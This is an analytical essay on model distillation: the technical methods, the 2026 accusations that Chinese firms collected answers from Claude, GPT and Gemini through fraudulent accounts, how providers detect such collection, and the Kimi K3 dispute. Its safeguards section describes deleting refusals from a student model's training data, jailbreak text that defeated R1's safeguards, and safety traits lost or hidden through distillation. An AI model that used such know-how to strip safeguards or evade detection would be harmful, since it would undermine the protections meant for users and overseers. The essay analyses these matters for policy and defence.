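A reasoning trace gives the student much more to learn from than a finished answer. One problem in DeepSeek's training data comes down to finding a positive whole number $n$ for which $\sqrt{n^4 + 289}$ is also a whole number. A student that sees only the answer, 12, learns almost nothing about how to solve the next problem. The trace calls the square root $m$ and rearranges the equation as

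$$(m - n^2)(m + n^2) = 289$$

The trace then lists the ways to write 289 as a product of two whole numbers, 1 × 289 and 17 × 17. It rejects the second because that would make $n$ zero. The first gives $n^2 = 144$, so $n = 12$, and the trace ends by checking that $12^4 + 289 = 145^2$. Fine-tuning trains the student to predict every step, including the rejected option and the check. Guo and colleagues argue that solutions written by people often leave out such reflection and verification, which makes them worse training material.

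Besides training on traces, DeepSeek used about 29 times as many tokens as the largest imitation run in the 2023 study, removed wrong answers and started from better base models. No experiment here varies these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the traces.

The 2023 finding that students learn what their data covers still held. DeepSeek's data was almost entirely mathematics and programming, as were most of the tests it reported. When Ettinger and colleagues tested the 32B student on other tasks, it did much worse. On AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges the quality of everyday chat answers, it scored 26.2, against 81.9 for the standard Qwen 2.5 model of the same size. It also did worse at following detailed instructions. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after the student's release, it scored 56.3%, 14 points lower than on the 2024 contest.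 Harder problems may explain some of that drop, since Qwen 3 32B also lost about 10 points.

R1 did very well on AlpacaEval 2, scoring 87.6 in DeepSeek's own tests, so the teacher had an ability that its student didn't pick up. DeepSeek's account suggests that the students' training data didn't show this ability. DeepSeek collected that data before R1's final round of reinforcement learning, when R1 scored 62.1.

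### How much computation a teacher saves

Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving in computing power is based partly on DeepSeek's distilled models. Their MATH-500 scores imply the much larger saving on mathematics, while their GPQA Diamond scores imply only a several-fold one. A figure that varies this much between tests is weak evidence about general ability, so the essay looks for models that did well on a broad range of tasks.

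One of these is Olmo 3. Its developers, Ettinger and colleagues, trained it partly on other models' answers. According to Epoch AI, it outperformed the best open models of its size while using a sixth of the tokens, which for models of equal size would mean a sixth of the computation. The developers claim only that it narrowed the gap to the best open-weight models. An updated version beat Qwen 3 32B by 78.1% to 70.9% on the 2025 AIME but lost by 57.5% to 67.3% on GPQA. Epoch AI treats the sixfold figure as an upper bound on what distillation contributed, because the training also included carefully selected data and reinforcement learning on the model itself.

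The essay's other example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which the company distils from its main ones. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge. They are weak evidence about output access, since OpenAI holds the teacher's weights and can train on its full probabilities.

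DeepSeek's distilled models fit the joint lab case better than the essay implies. According to a note in the essay, these models had access to the teacher's token probabilities, but the paper by Guo and colleagues describes ordinary fine-tuning on generated text. So at least the savings on mathematics and science came from the kind of data that a member with output access could collect.

The overall estimate therefore rests on two narrow tests, a model whose developers changed many things at once, and guesses about the size of OpenAI's models. Epoch AI is more confident about extreme cases and would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

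### Students that make their own attempts

DeepSeek's students were trained only on text that the teacher had written. In on-policy distillation, the student instead writes answers and the teacher or a substitute corrects them. The simplest way to do this with a text-only service is to send every attempt to the teacher for a score, but a student may make millions of attempts, and each score requires a query.

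*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a cheaper method. The trainer collects the teacher's answers once, then trains a second model, the critic, to distinguish them from the student's. The student writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the critic's scores are the rewards in the same kind of reinforcement learning DeepSeek used for R1. As the student improves, the critic has to find subtler differences.

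If the critic gives the teacher's answer a score of $D(y)$ and the student's $N$ attempts scores of $D_1, \dots, D_N$, its training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{\,D_i - D(y)}\right)$$

which is small when the teacher's answer scores well above the attempts. Cui and colleagues noticed that this can make the critic a poor marker. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2 and the student makes two attempts. If both score 0, the loss is 0.13. If one scores 1 and the other −1, the average is the same, but the loss rises to 0.18. The critic therefore has an incentive to give all of the student's attempts the same mark, and then the student can't tell which of them to repeat. When the researchers trained a 3B Qwen student on answers from GPT-5, about 8.5% of its groups of attempts had nearly identical scores. They added a penalty for bunched scores, which cut this to below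 2%, and report better results with several teachers and students.

Those results came from general conversation, where other models and people judged the answers, so they may partly reflect style. In the mathematics experiment in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, grading closed most of the gap to the teacher, which is better evidence of a gain in ability. The critic method needs only a fixed collection of teacher answers, so a member of a joint lab could collect them under its normal quota and then do months of further training without sending another query.

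### The work that a teacher can't do

Developers who train such models don't think copying explains most of a student's final ability. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, a post from August, Nathan Lambert (2026), one of the researchers behind Olmo 3, describes the teacher's answers as the start of a long process. They give the student its first examples of how to reason in a new field. The developer must then generate and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning. The blogger beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, likewise calls distilled data a "cold start" and says the big improvements come later.

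The advantage formula shows why a cold start helps. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they all have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Suppose the model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts. The chance that a group of 16 contains at least one success is

$$1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 1.6\%$$

so nearly all the computation goes to waste. If the teacher's examples raise the success rate to one in ten, the chance becomes $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. From there, reinforcement learning can improve the student without the teacher, and in principle take it beyond what the teacher can do.

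R1-Zero showed that a model can get started without a teacher. According to beren, a developer can also have its own model attempt each problem many times, fine-tune it on the successes and repeat, though this wastes some computation. Or it can pay human experts to write solutions, as American companies do on a large scale. He thinks the serious obstacles are building enough varied practice tasks, checking answers reliably and stopping the model from earning rewards by cheating, and copied answers don't solve any of these problems.

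Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. He also doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest American models to grade their students' attempts, since this would be expensive and the grades would be unreliable. The 2026 experiments with grading don't really contradict him, because they used small students and mostly compared different ways of copying a teacher, whereas he is describing companies that already train strong models. He expects copied answers to be most useful in a field that the student's developer hasn't yet entered, such as research-level physics. A joint lab's model would presumably be ahead in several such fields, and its members would have the most to gain in those fields.

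### The best teacher is often not the strongest model

A developer that wants teaching material may not need the most capable model. *OpenThoughts* (2025), an open project on training data for reasoning, compared R1 as a teacher with QwQ-32B, a much smaller Qwen model. R1 scored 8 to 23 points higher on three difficult tests, but students trained on QwQ-32B's answers outscored those trained on R1's by an average of 1.9 points in programming and 2.6 in mathematics.

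In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) again found that the highest-scoring model isn't necessarily the best teacher, this time for agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer. The choice of practice tasks mattered more than the choice of teacher. They tried 95 sources of tasks with the same training method, and the students' success rates at fixing real software bugs ranged from zero to 32%. With the best sources and 100,000 examples, they raised a 32B Qwen model's average across seven tests from 22.8% to 44.8%. Lambert similarly says that, for reasoning data, good prompts are now often harder to get than good answers.

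These findings weaken the case for guarding the most capable model's answers more closely than those of other models. A member that wants to teach its student ordinary mathematics or programming can use an open-weight model, which has no quota and no operator watching the traffic. But open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, and they can't demonstrate a skill that only the joint model has.

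### Whether refusals and other safeguards carry over

In a joint lab, members would vote on both who may use the model and what it must refuse to do. A student can learn some of these refusals, because they are among the answers it is trained to predict. The imitation models that Gudibande and colleagues trained learned to turn down questionable requests much as ChatGPT did, and they produced less toxic text as they were trained on more of ChatGPT's answers.

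For the same reason, the trainer can leave refusals out. *ThinkSafe* (2026) and *SafeSteer* (2026) both describe ways to add safety training to a model, but they also show how much control the trainer has over what the student learns. *SafeSteer* adjusted a teacher so that it refused nearly everything, including almost all of 805 harmless requests. On-policy distillation from this teacher then made students safer without teaching them to refuse harmless requests. *SafeSteer* counted refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases. A member that wanted a student without safeguards could use a similar search to delete refusals from the student's training data.

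Even a trainer that wants to keep the safeguards can't count on copying them intact. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that a student's level of safety depends on its teacher, and that a larger or more capable teacher doesn't reliably produce a safer student. Safety training can also reduce other abilities. A 14B Qwen model lost about half of its general usefulness after safety training on reasoning traces from the smallest R1 student. *ThinkSafe* found that students lost some reasoning ability when their safety examples came from another model, even one of similar size, and recommends having the student generate the examples itself. According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training on short standard refusals can restore a reasoning model's safeguards but may substantially damage its reasoning. A state in a hurry to build a capable student would therefore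 have a reason to skip safety training.

DeepSeek's student models missed much of R1's safety training. R1 learned to avoid harmful replies partly in its last round of reinforcement learning, which came after the students' training data had been collected, and the students had no such round. DeepSeek added safety details to its paper in response to reviewers (Scientific American, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*), but its safety tests don't cover the students.

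Some of R1's protection came from a filter on DeepSeek's online service, which flags conversations containing suspicious keywords and has a second model review them. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of DeepSeek's own set of risky questions, and to 85.9% when the questions came with text designed to get round its safeguards. With the filter, those rates fell to 8.5% and 4.3%. A joint lab could run a similar filter on its own servers, but a student model trained on the answers wouldn't include it.

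Traits can also pass to a student without appearing in its training data. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers altered a teacher's behaviour, had it write text on unrelated subjects and found that students trained on the text acquired the same behaviour. A member that deleted every refusal from the training data might therefore still pass on some of the teacher's caution, or some hidden fault. The paper notes that tests of distilled models usually measure whether the student kept the teacher's skills, but not whether it kept the teacher's safety properties. Inspectors who found a member's student would have to test its safeguards directly, whatever they knew about the joint model's safeguards.

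## The campaigns against Claude: collecting answers at scale from a provider that forbids it

DeepSeek owned the teacher behind its six distilled models. In February 2026, the American developer Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting answers from its model Claude, a teacher they had no right to use. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so these accounts broke its rules whatever their owners did with the answers.

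### What each company collected

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against set criteria, and uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions | Details attached to the requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, operating a computer, vision and, later, reasoning traces | The same kind of details matched the public profiles of senior staff |
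| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request details and infrastructure, with timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. DeepSeek made varied requests, though, asking Claude to grade answers as well as write material for DeepSeek's models to copy. Anthropic thinks the requests involving politically sensitive questions were probably meant to help train those models to steer users away from censored topics.

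Anthropic says it is highly confident in all three identifications, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. The disclosure describes this evidence without reproducing it, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and uses the disclosure to argue for American limits on chip exports to China.

Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. If a joint lab gave its members each new model on the day of release, a member already set up to collect answers could start on it just as quickly.

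### How much text this was

The amount of training data can't be estimated from the number of exchanges without knowing their length. In his newsletter, Interconnects, Nathan Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. Epoch AI's figure of about 100 billion for MiniMax alone implies fewer than 8,000 tokens per exchange. Either amount could make a real difference to a model's later training. Lambert notes that Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens of example answers, and says that a set ten times larger would be quite reasonable. But not all of the text would end up in a student model's training data. For example, a model used to clean existing data may process many tokens to produce a few good ones.

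DeepSeek's share was much smaller. Its 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the 800,000 answers it used to train its own distilled models. Interconnects predicted that the exchanges would have a negligible effect on the company's next model, and Lambert later suggested that DeepSeek used them to start off an internal model or run a small experiment.

Lambert's estimate implies fewer tokens per company than CNAS's report does. CNAS says that even divided among the three companies, the tokens would exceed R1's whole set of example answers, which it puts at 6.4 billion tokens, "by orders of magnitude". An equal third of Lambert's estimate would be 8 to 21 times as large as that set, or about one order of magnitude. The companies didn't collect equal thirds, though, and at Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, which is less than R1's set.

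Large-scale collection continued after Anthropic's disclosure. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That is more in 45 days than the three earlier campaigns combined. It averages about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only 26 a day per account, which a busy office worker might reach. A per-account limit strict enough to stop such collection would also inconvenience ordinary customers.

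### Reports from OpenAI and Google

On 12 February, eleven days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI sent a memo on the same subject to the US House of Representatives' committee on competition with China. Bloomberg saw the memo, and the Taipei Times (2026) carried its report. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers. It said an internal review had linked accounts to DeepSeek employees who were getting round its restrictions and had written code to collect answers automatically. It connected most of the distillation it had seen to China, and some to Russia. Published reports on the memo don't give the number of exchanges involved, so the scale is hard to compare with that of the campaigns against Claude.

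Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on the same day, describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The prompts covered a wide variety of tasks, and Google thinks the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. CNAS uses Lambert's method to convert the prompts into an estimated 1 to 2.5 billion tokens. This estimate may be too high, because the method assumes long replies and Google says it withheld the reasoning.

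Google didn't name the company responsible. It says it has seen such attempts from researchers and private companies around the world, so the practice isn't confined to a few Chinese developers. A joint lab would have reason to apply the same checks to every member, including close allies.

### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies that deal with intelligence, cybersecurity and federal crime published a joint advisory. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's disclosure. They say that the six took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting in late 2024 at the latest. The advisory says this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". As The Next Web's *US intelligence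 advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out, that is a weaker claim than saying the government directed it. (A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on the country's AI development.)

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much effort a company put into collecting answers. But the answers may have helped less than the company hoped. Interconnects mentions many cases in which a teacher model's answers unexpectedly made the student model worse.

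A direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the copied answers. CNAS says this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outside analyst has. It argues that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't run these campaigns if they didn't help. That is a good reason to think the answers were of some use, but companies would also pay for answers that were only a useful supplement.

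Helen Toner, who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, had given a more cautious view in April. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) says that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development but can't steal a whole model. Toner thought it unlikely to be the only, or even the main, reason Chinese companies keep up with American ones. A White House memo from the same week, quoted in Defense One's *China has 'deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns' to steal US AI models* (2026), says that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can appear comparable on some tests. Toner relied on public information, and the agencies may have seen more, but they published nothing that measures how much the six companies depend on copied answers.

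#### Which versions of R1 and V3?

The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and its general-purpose model V3 "between late 2024 and mid-2025". Most of the twelve weren't yet available in early 2025, when the advisory says R1 was released. DeepSeek also released an updated R1. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, dates the update to June 2025. The table compares the twelve models' release dates with those of both versions of R1.

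| Teachers listed | Release | Could have helped train the first R1? | Could have helped train the updated R1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | February to April 2025 | No | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if the advisory means GPT-4.1 mini and nano | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Late May 2025 | No | Barely |
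| Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July to September 2025 | No | No |

The four newest teachers were released too late to be used for either version of R1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released well after mid-2025. They could have contributed to later versions of V3, since DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 towards the end of the year. Most likely, the agencies combined several versions under two names and gave a period too short to cover the whole list.

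DeepSeek may still have used every model on the list, but most of the list can't support a claim about the original R1, which made the company famous. Nor can it show that copied answers were a large hidden cost of the original V3, the source of the $5.6 million training cost. The advisory calls that figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but doesn't estimate that cost. Suspicion about the original R1 doesn't depend on this list, since OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating soon after R1's release whether DeepSeek had improperly obtained OpenAI's data.

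Other entries raise different problems. The models listed for Moonshot include GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights, so anyone could run it and collect its answers without a fraudulent account. The claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5 also has a timing problem, and Lambert had thought such training unlikely a month earlier. According to the advisory, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for internal software work. That broke Anthropic's rules, but many paying customers use the product for the same purpose. Before accusing a member, a joint lab would need to distinguish ordinary use from answer collection more carefully than the advisory does.

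#### Three recommendations

The agencies recommend that American AI companies do three things:

- Look for suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, such as a new account that uses its full allowance at once or a subscription that carries as much traffic as a large business.
- Subtly alter the answers they give to suspected collectors, to make them less useful for training.
- Compare what they see with other developers, cloud companies and the services that pass requests between them.

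The Next Web objects to the second recommendation because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. In a joint lab, that customer might be a government that owns part of the model and relies on it for official decisions.

### Four kinds of signal

CNAS sorts the evidence a provider can use into four kinds of signal: prompt (what is requested), identity (who sends the request), network (where it comes from) and behavioural (how the sender behaves over time). The table shows how these apply to the Claude campaigns and to a member of a joint lab.

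| Signal | What the provider examines | Use against the Claude campaigns | Use against a member state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The tasks requested and the model's answers | Revealed repeated requests for narrow, valuable skills | Still useful, but official work is also repetitive |
| Identity | Account, payment method, age of account | Connected accounts to each other and to company staff | Confirms a customer the lab already knows |
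| Network | The address and location a request comes from | Helped attribute the traffic | Confirms a permitted location |
| Behaviour | Volume, timing and patterns across accounts | Revealed coordinated traffic and MiniMax's quick switch | Shows changes in use, but not the reason for them |

The signals work best in combination. An honest customer could easily write one prompt that Anthropic gives as typical, which describes Claude as "an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge". Anthropic became suspicious when variations on such prompts, all aimed at the same skill, arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests at synchronized times.

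A developer has nearly complete information about requests sent to its own service. If a customer uses the same model through a cloud company such as Amazon, the cloud company has that information, and the developer may see very little. Amazon promises customers that it won't share their prompts or the model's answers with the developer, which can make collection harder to detect. Collectors also use intermediaries that hide the collectors' identities and mix their requests with other customers' traffic. CNAS points out that the prompts must still reach the model, so whoever runs it can read them even without knowing who sent them.

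### When the collector is a member

Most of Anthropic's investigation went into finding out who was behind the accounts. Tracing them to DeepSeek was enough to establish a breach, because Anthropic didn't allow DeepSeek to use Claude at all. A joint lab would already know that a request came from, say, the Japanese finance ministry, and that the ministry was entitled to send it. To establish a breach, the lab would have to find out why the ministry wanted the answer.

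CNAS defines adversarial distillation as something a foreign adversary does through unauthorised access, which excludes a treaty partner with a valid account. Google's definition fits a joint project better because it describes an adversary who uses "legitimate access" to gather material for training a new model. Google can treat this as a violation because its terms forbid distillation from Gemini without permission. Members of a joint lab would have to agree on a similar rule before the lab could accuse any of them of breaking it.

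In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman recommend that American companies verify the identity of heavy users, enforce geographic limits, and slow down or block accounts that appear to be collecting answers at scale. The first two measures would make little difference in a jointly controlled project, because a member would pass both checks. The third depends on distinguishing such collection from a member government's normal use.

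Anthropic lists three typical features of a distillation campaign: a massive volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that matches what is most valuable for training a model. Ordinary government use can also have these features. A tax office that used one template to draft a million letters would show the first two. A government that used the model mainly for programming would show the third, because programming is valuable to customers as well as to trainers. An overnight switch to a new model, like MiniMax's, would also look normal in a government, since an IT department can move every ministry by changing one setting.

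Suppose a government has 500,000 staff who each send the joint model 20 requests a day. This ordinary use comes to 10 million requests a day, and within two days it would exceed the total from the three campaigns in Anthropic's disclosure. If the government also collected 800,000 answers over a year to train a student model, as many as DeepSeek used, it would add about 2,200 requests a day, or one in every 4,600.

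Now give the lab a detector that catches 90% of the collecting requests and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones. Each day it would flag about

$$0.9 \times 2{,}200 \approx 2{,}000 \quad\text{collecting requests and}\quad 0.01 \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 100{,}000 \quad\text{ordinary ones}$$

so only about one flag in fifty would be correct. The lab could watch the daily total instead, but the collection would raise it by only about 0.02%, and a ministry that started using the model for a new task could have the same effect. A more accurate detector would help. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary request in 10,000, about two thirds of its flags would be correct. To build one, the lab would need good examples of how governments normally use the model.

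Toner warns that many measures against distillation would probably catch legitimate customers too. A company that blocks the wrong customer may lose some business, but a joint lab that blocked a member by mistake could interrupt public services and start a diplomatic dispute. The lab would therefore probably need stronger evidence than a company would before acting.

### What a joint lab could check

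A joint lab would have some advantages over Anthropic. The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal has nine founders, and their governments could issue every official a personal account. If a single operator ran the model, it could keep complete logs, with no cloud company or reseller in between. American companies hesitate to share what they see because it's unclear how competition law and communications privacy law apply. CNAS wants the government to clarify both. The members of a joint lab could write the rules for sharing logs into their agreement.

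They could also agree to audits, which might work better than automatic detection when collection is rare. Suppose auditors pick 10,000 of a government's requests at random each year and ask the officials who sent them what they were for. If one request in 4,600 was for collection, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{4{,}600}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 89\%$$

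The auditors would still have to recognise it. A set of mathematics problems might be for training a student model or for a school examination, and a request to grade another model's answers might come from a department choosing which software to buy. Auditors could check these explanations by asking for the examination paper or the purchasing file.

They could also compare a member's requests with that member's own AI projects, as Anthropic did when it checked the timing of MiniMax's traffic against MiniMax's product plans. This would require members to declare training runs that are far below the compute cap in the "Intelsat for AGI" draft.

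Governments may not want anyone to read their logs, especially if the operator answers to the largest member, because the logs could reveal negotiating positions, military plans and details about citizens. To handle the disclosure of AI companies' safety information, Toner describes having an independent auditor work on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. A joint lab could similarly let auditors read a member's logs in that member's offices. CNAS suggests that companies compare digital fingerprints of suspicious prompts rather than the prompts themselves. Fingerprints could show that several ministries were sending the same template, but not whether the template was for writing letters or for teaching a student model to program.

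An audit of requests would miss a government that saved the answers to its staff's ordinary questions, as a local licensee could. At 10 million answers a day and 1,000 tokens per answer, it would have 400 billion tokens in 40 days, as much as the top of Lambert's range for Moonshot and MiniMax. Much of this would be routine office work, but it would also include answers to the government's scientists and programmers. To find out whether the government was training a model on the answers, auditors would have to inspect its computers and training data.

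## Kimi K3: how much of a rival's progress comes from copied answers

If auditors found copied answers in a member's training data, they would still have to judge how much those answers had improved its model. The dispute over Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026, is largely about this question. American officials say Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model at the time. Because the accusation concerns answers, not weights, K3 tests how close a rival can get to a developer that guards its weights but sells access to its model.

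### Close behind on most tests

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, according to Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). Its network includes 896 "experts", groups of parameters that specialise during training, but only 16 process any one token. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot published the weights on 27 July and lets anyone download, modify and fine-tune them.

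The announcement compares K3 with closed models on 35 tests, six of which appear in the table. The scores are percentages, except for GDPval-AA, which rates models by comparing their work head to head.

| Test | K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| SWE Marathon (long programming tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
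| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert questions) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work) | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 | 1600 |

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counts 30 tests on which K3 beat Opus 4.8, 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Fable 5. Fable 5 may be a little better than its scores suggest, because Opus 4.8 took over some requests that Fable 5 refused. Moonshot AI itself says K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a "noticeable gap in user experience".

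Some outside tests gave similar results. K3 scored 57 on a widely used index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Developers preferred K3's web page code in blind comparisons (Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026)). Analysts hadn't expected a Chinese model at Fable's level until early 2027, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

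K3 did much worse on tests Moonshot left out. scaling01 points out that Moonshot's 35 tests include no serious mathematics and nothing on hacking, biology or chemistry. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports British and American government tests of K3's hacking skills. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier open-weight model at such tasks. The testers also asked the models to turn flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, while K3 did not gain it in any.

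### How many months behind

Estimates of K3's lag depend heavily on which tests they include. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tries to put all models and tests on one scale. It assumes that a model with capability $c$ will get a score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(c-d)}}$$

on a test with difficulty $d$, where $a$ measures how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. If $a = 1$, raising $c - d$ from 0 to 0.5 adds 12 points to the score, but raising it from 2.5 to 3 adds only 3, because the model is already near the top. All the models in Moonshot's table score above 90% on GPQA Diamond, so a real difference between them would hardly show there.

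| Measurement | Lag |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, January 2023 to October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 (CAISI) | About 6 months |
| K3 on the Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| K3 on the ECI, preliminary (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

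For each day in the period it studied, Epoch AI (2026) took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. This is generous to the open-weight model, which counts as caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of recalculations with resampled data. The six-month figure uses a stricter test, in which the open-weight model's estimated score must be higher than the leading model's. Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be even wider, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models.

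CAISI's longer lags suggest the same conclusion. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five subject areas and put it about eight months behind. The table's lag for GLM-5.2 is the time since the release of GPT-5.2, which CAISI (2026) considers about equally capable.

On the ECI, K3 scored between two OpenAI models released in February and March 2026. A developer that started copying those models at release would have had more than four months to collect their answers and train on them. It would have had much less time to do this with Fable 5.

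### Eighteen days of access

The table combines launch dates from scaling01 with the dates of an American export restriction, which Lawfare describes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 May | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department forces Anthropic to withdraw it |
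| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 |
| 22 July | The White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights |
| 8 September | Three US agencies repeat the accusation |

Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3, but customers could use it for only about 18 of those days. On 22 July, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model" (Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026)). CyberScoop noted that he didn't explain how the government got this information. In their September advisory, the agencies went further and said that Moonshot had used significant Fable 5 data to train K3.

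Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the accusation some support. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and reports one case of illicit distillation involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. That case count alone doesn't show when the collector got the answers or what those answers contributed to a finished model.

Lambert thinks that, given the timing, Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. It wasn't because Moonshot lacked time to collect answers and train on them. Suppose it wanted 10 billion tokens, half as many as Olmo 3's set of example answers. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, and at 10,000 tokens each, that rate would supply 10 billion tokens in under two days. Moonshot's figures imply that K3 uses at least 50 billion parameters for each token. If the real number is 100 billion, one pass through the answers would cost

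$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{10} = 6 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

which 1,000 chips could do in about four hours if each sustained $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second.

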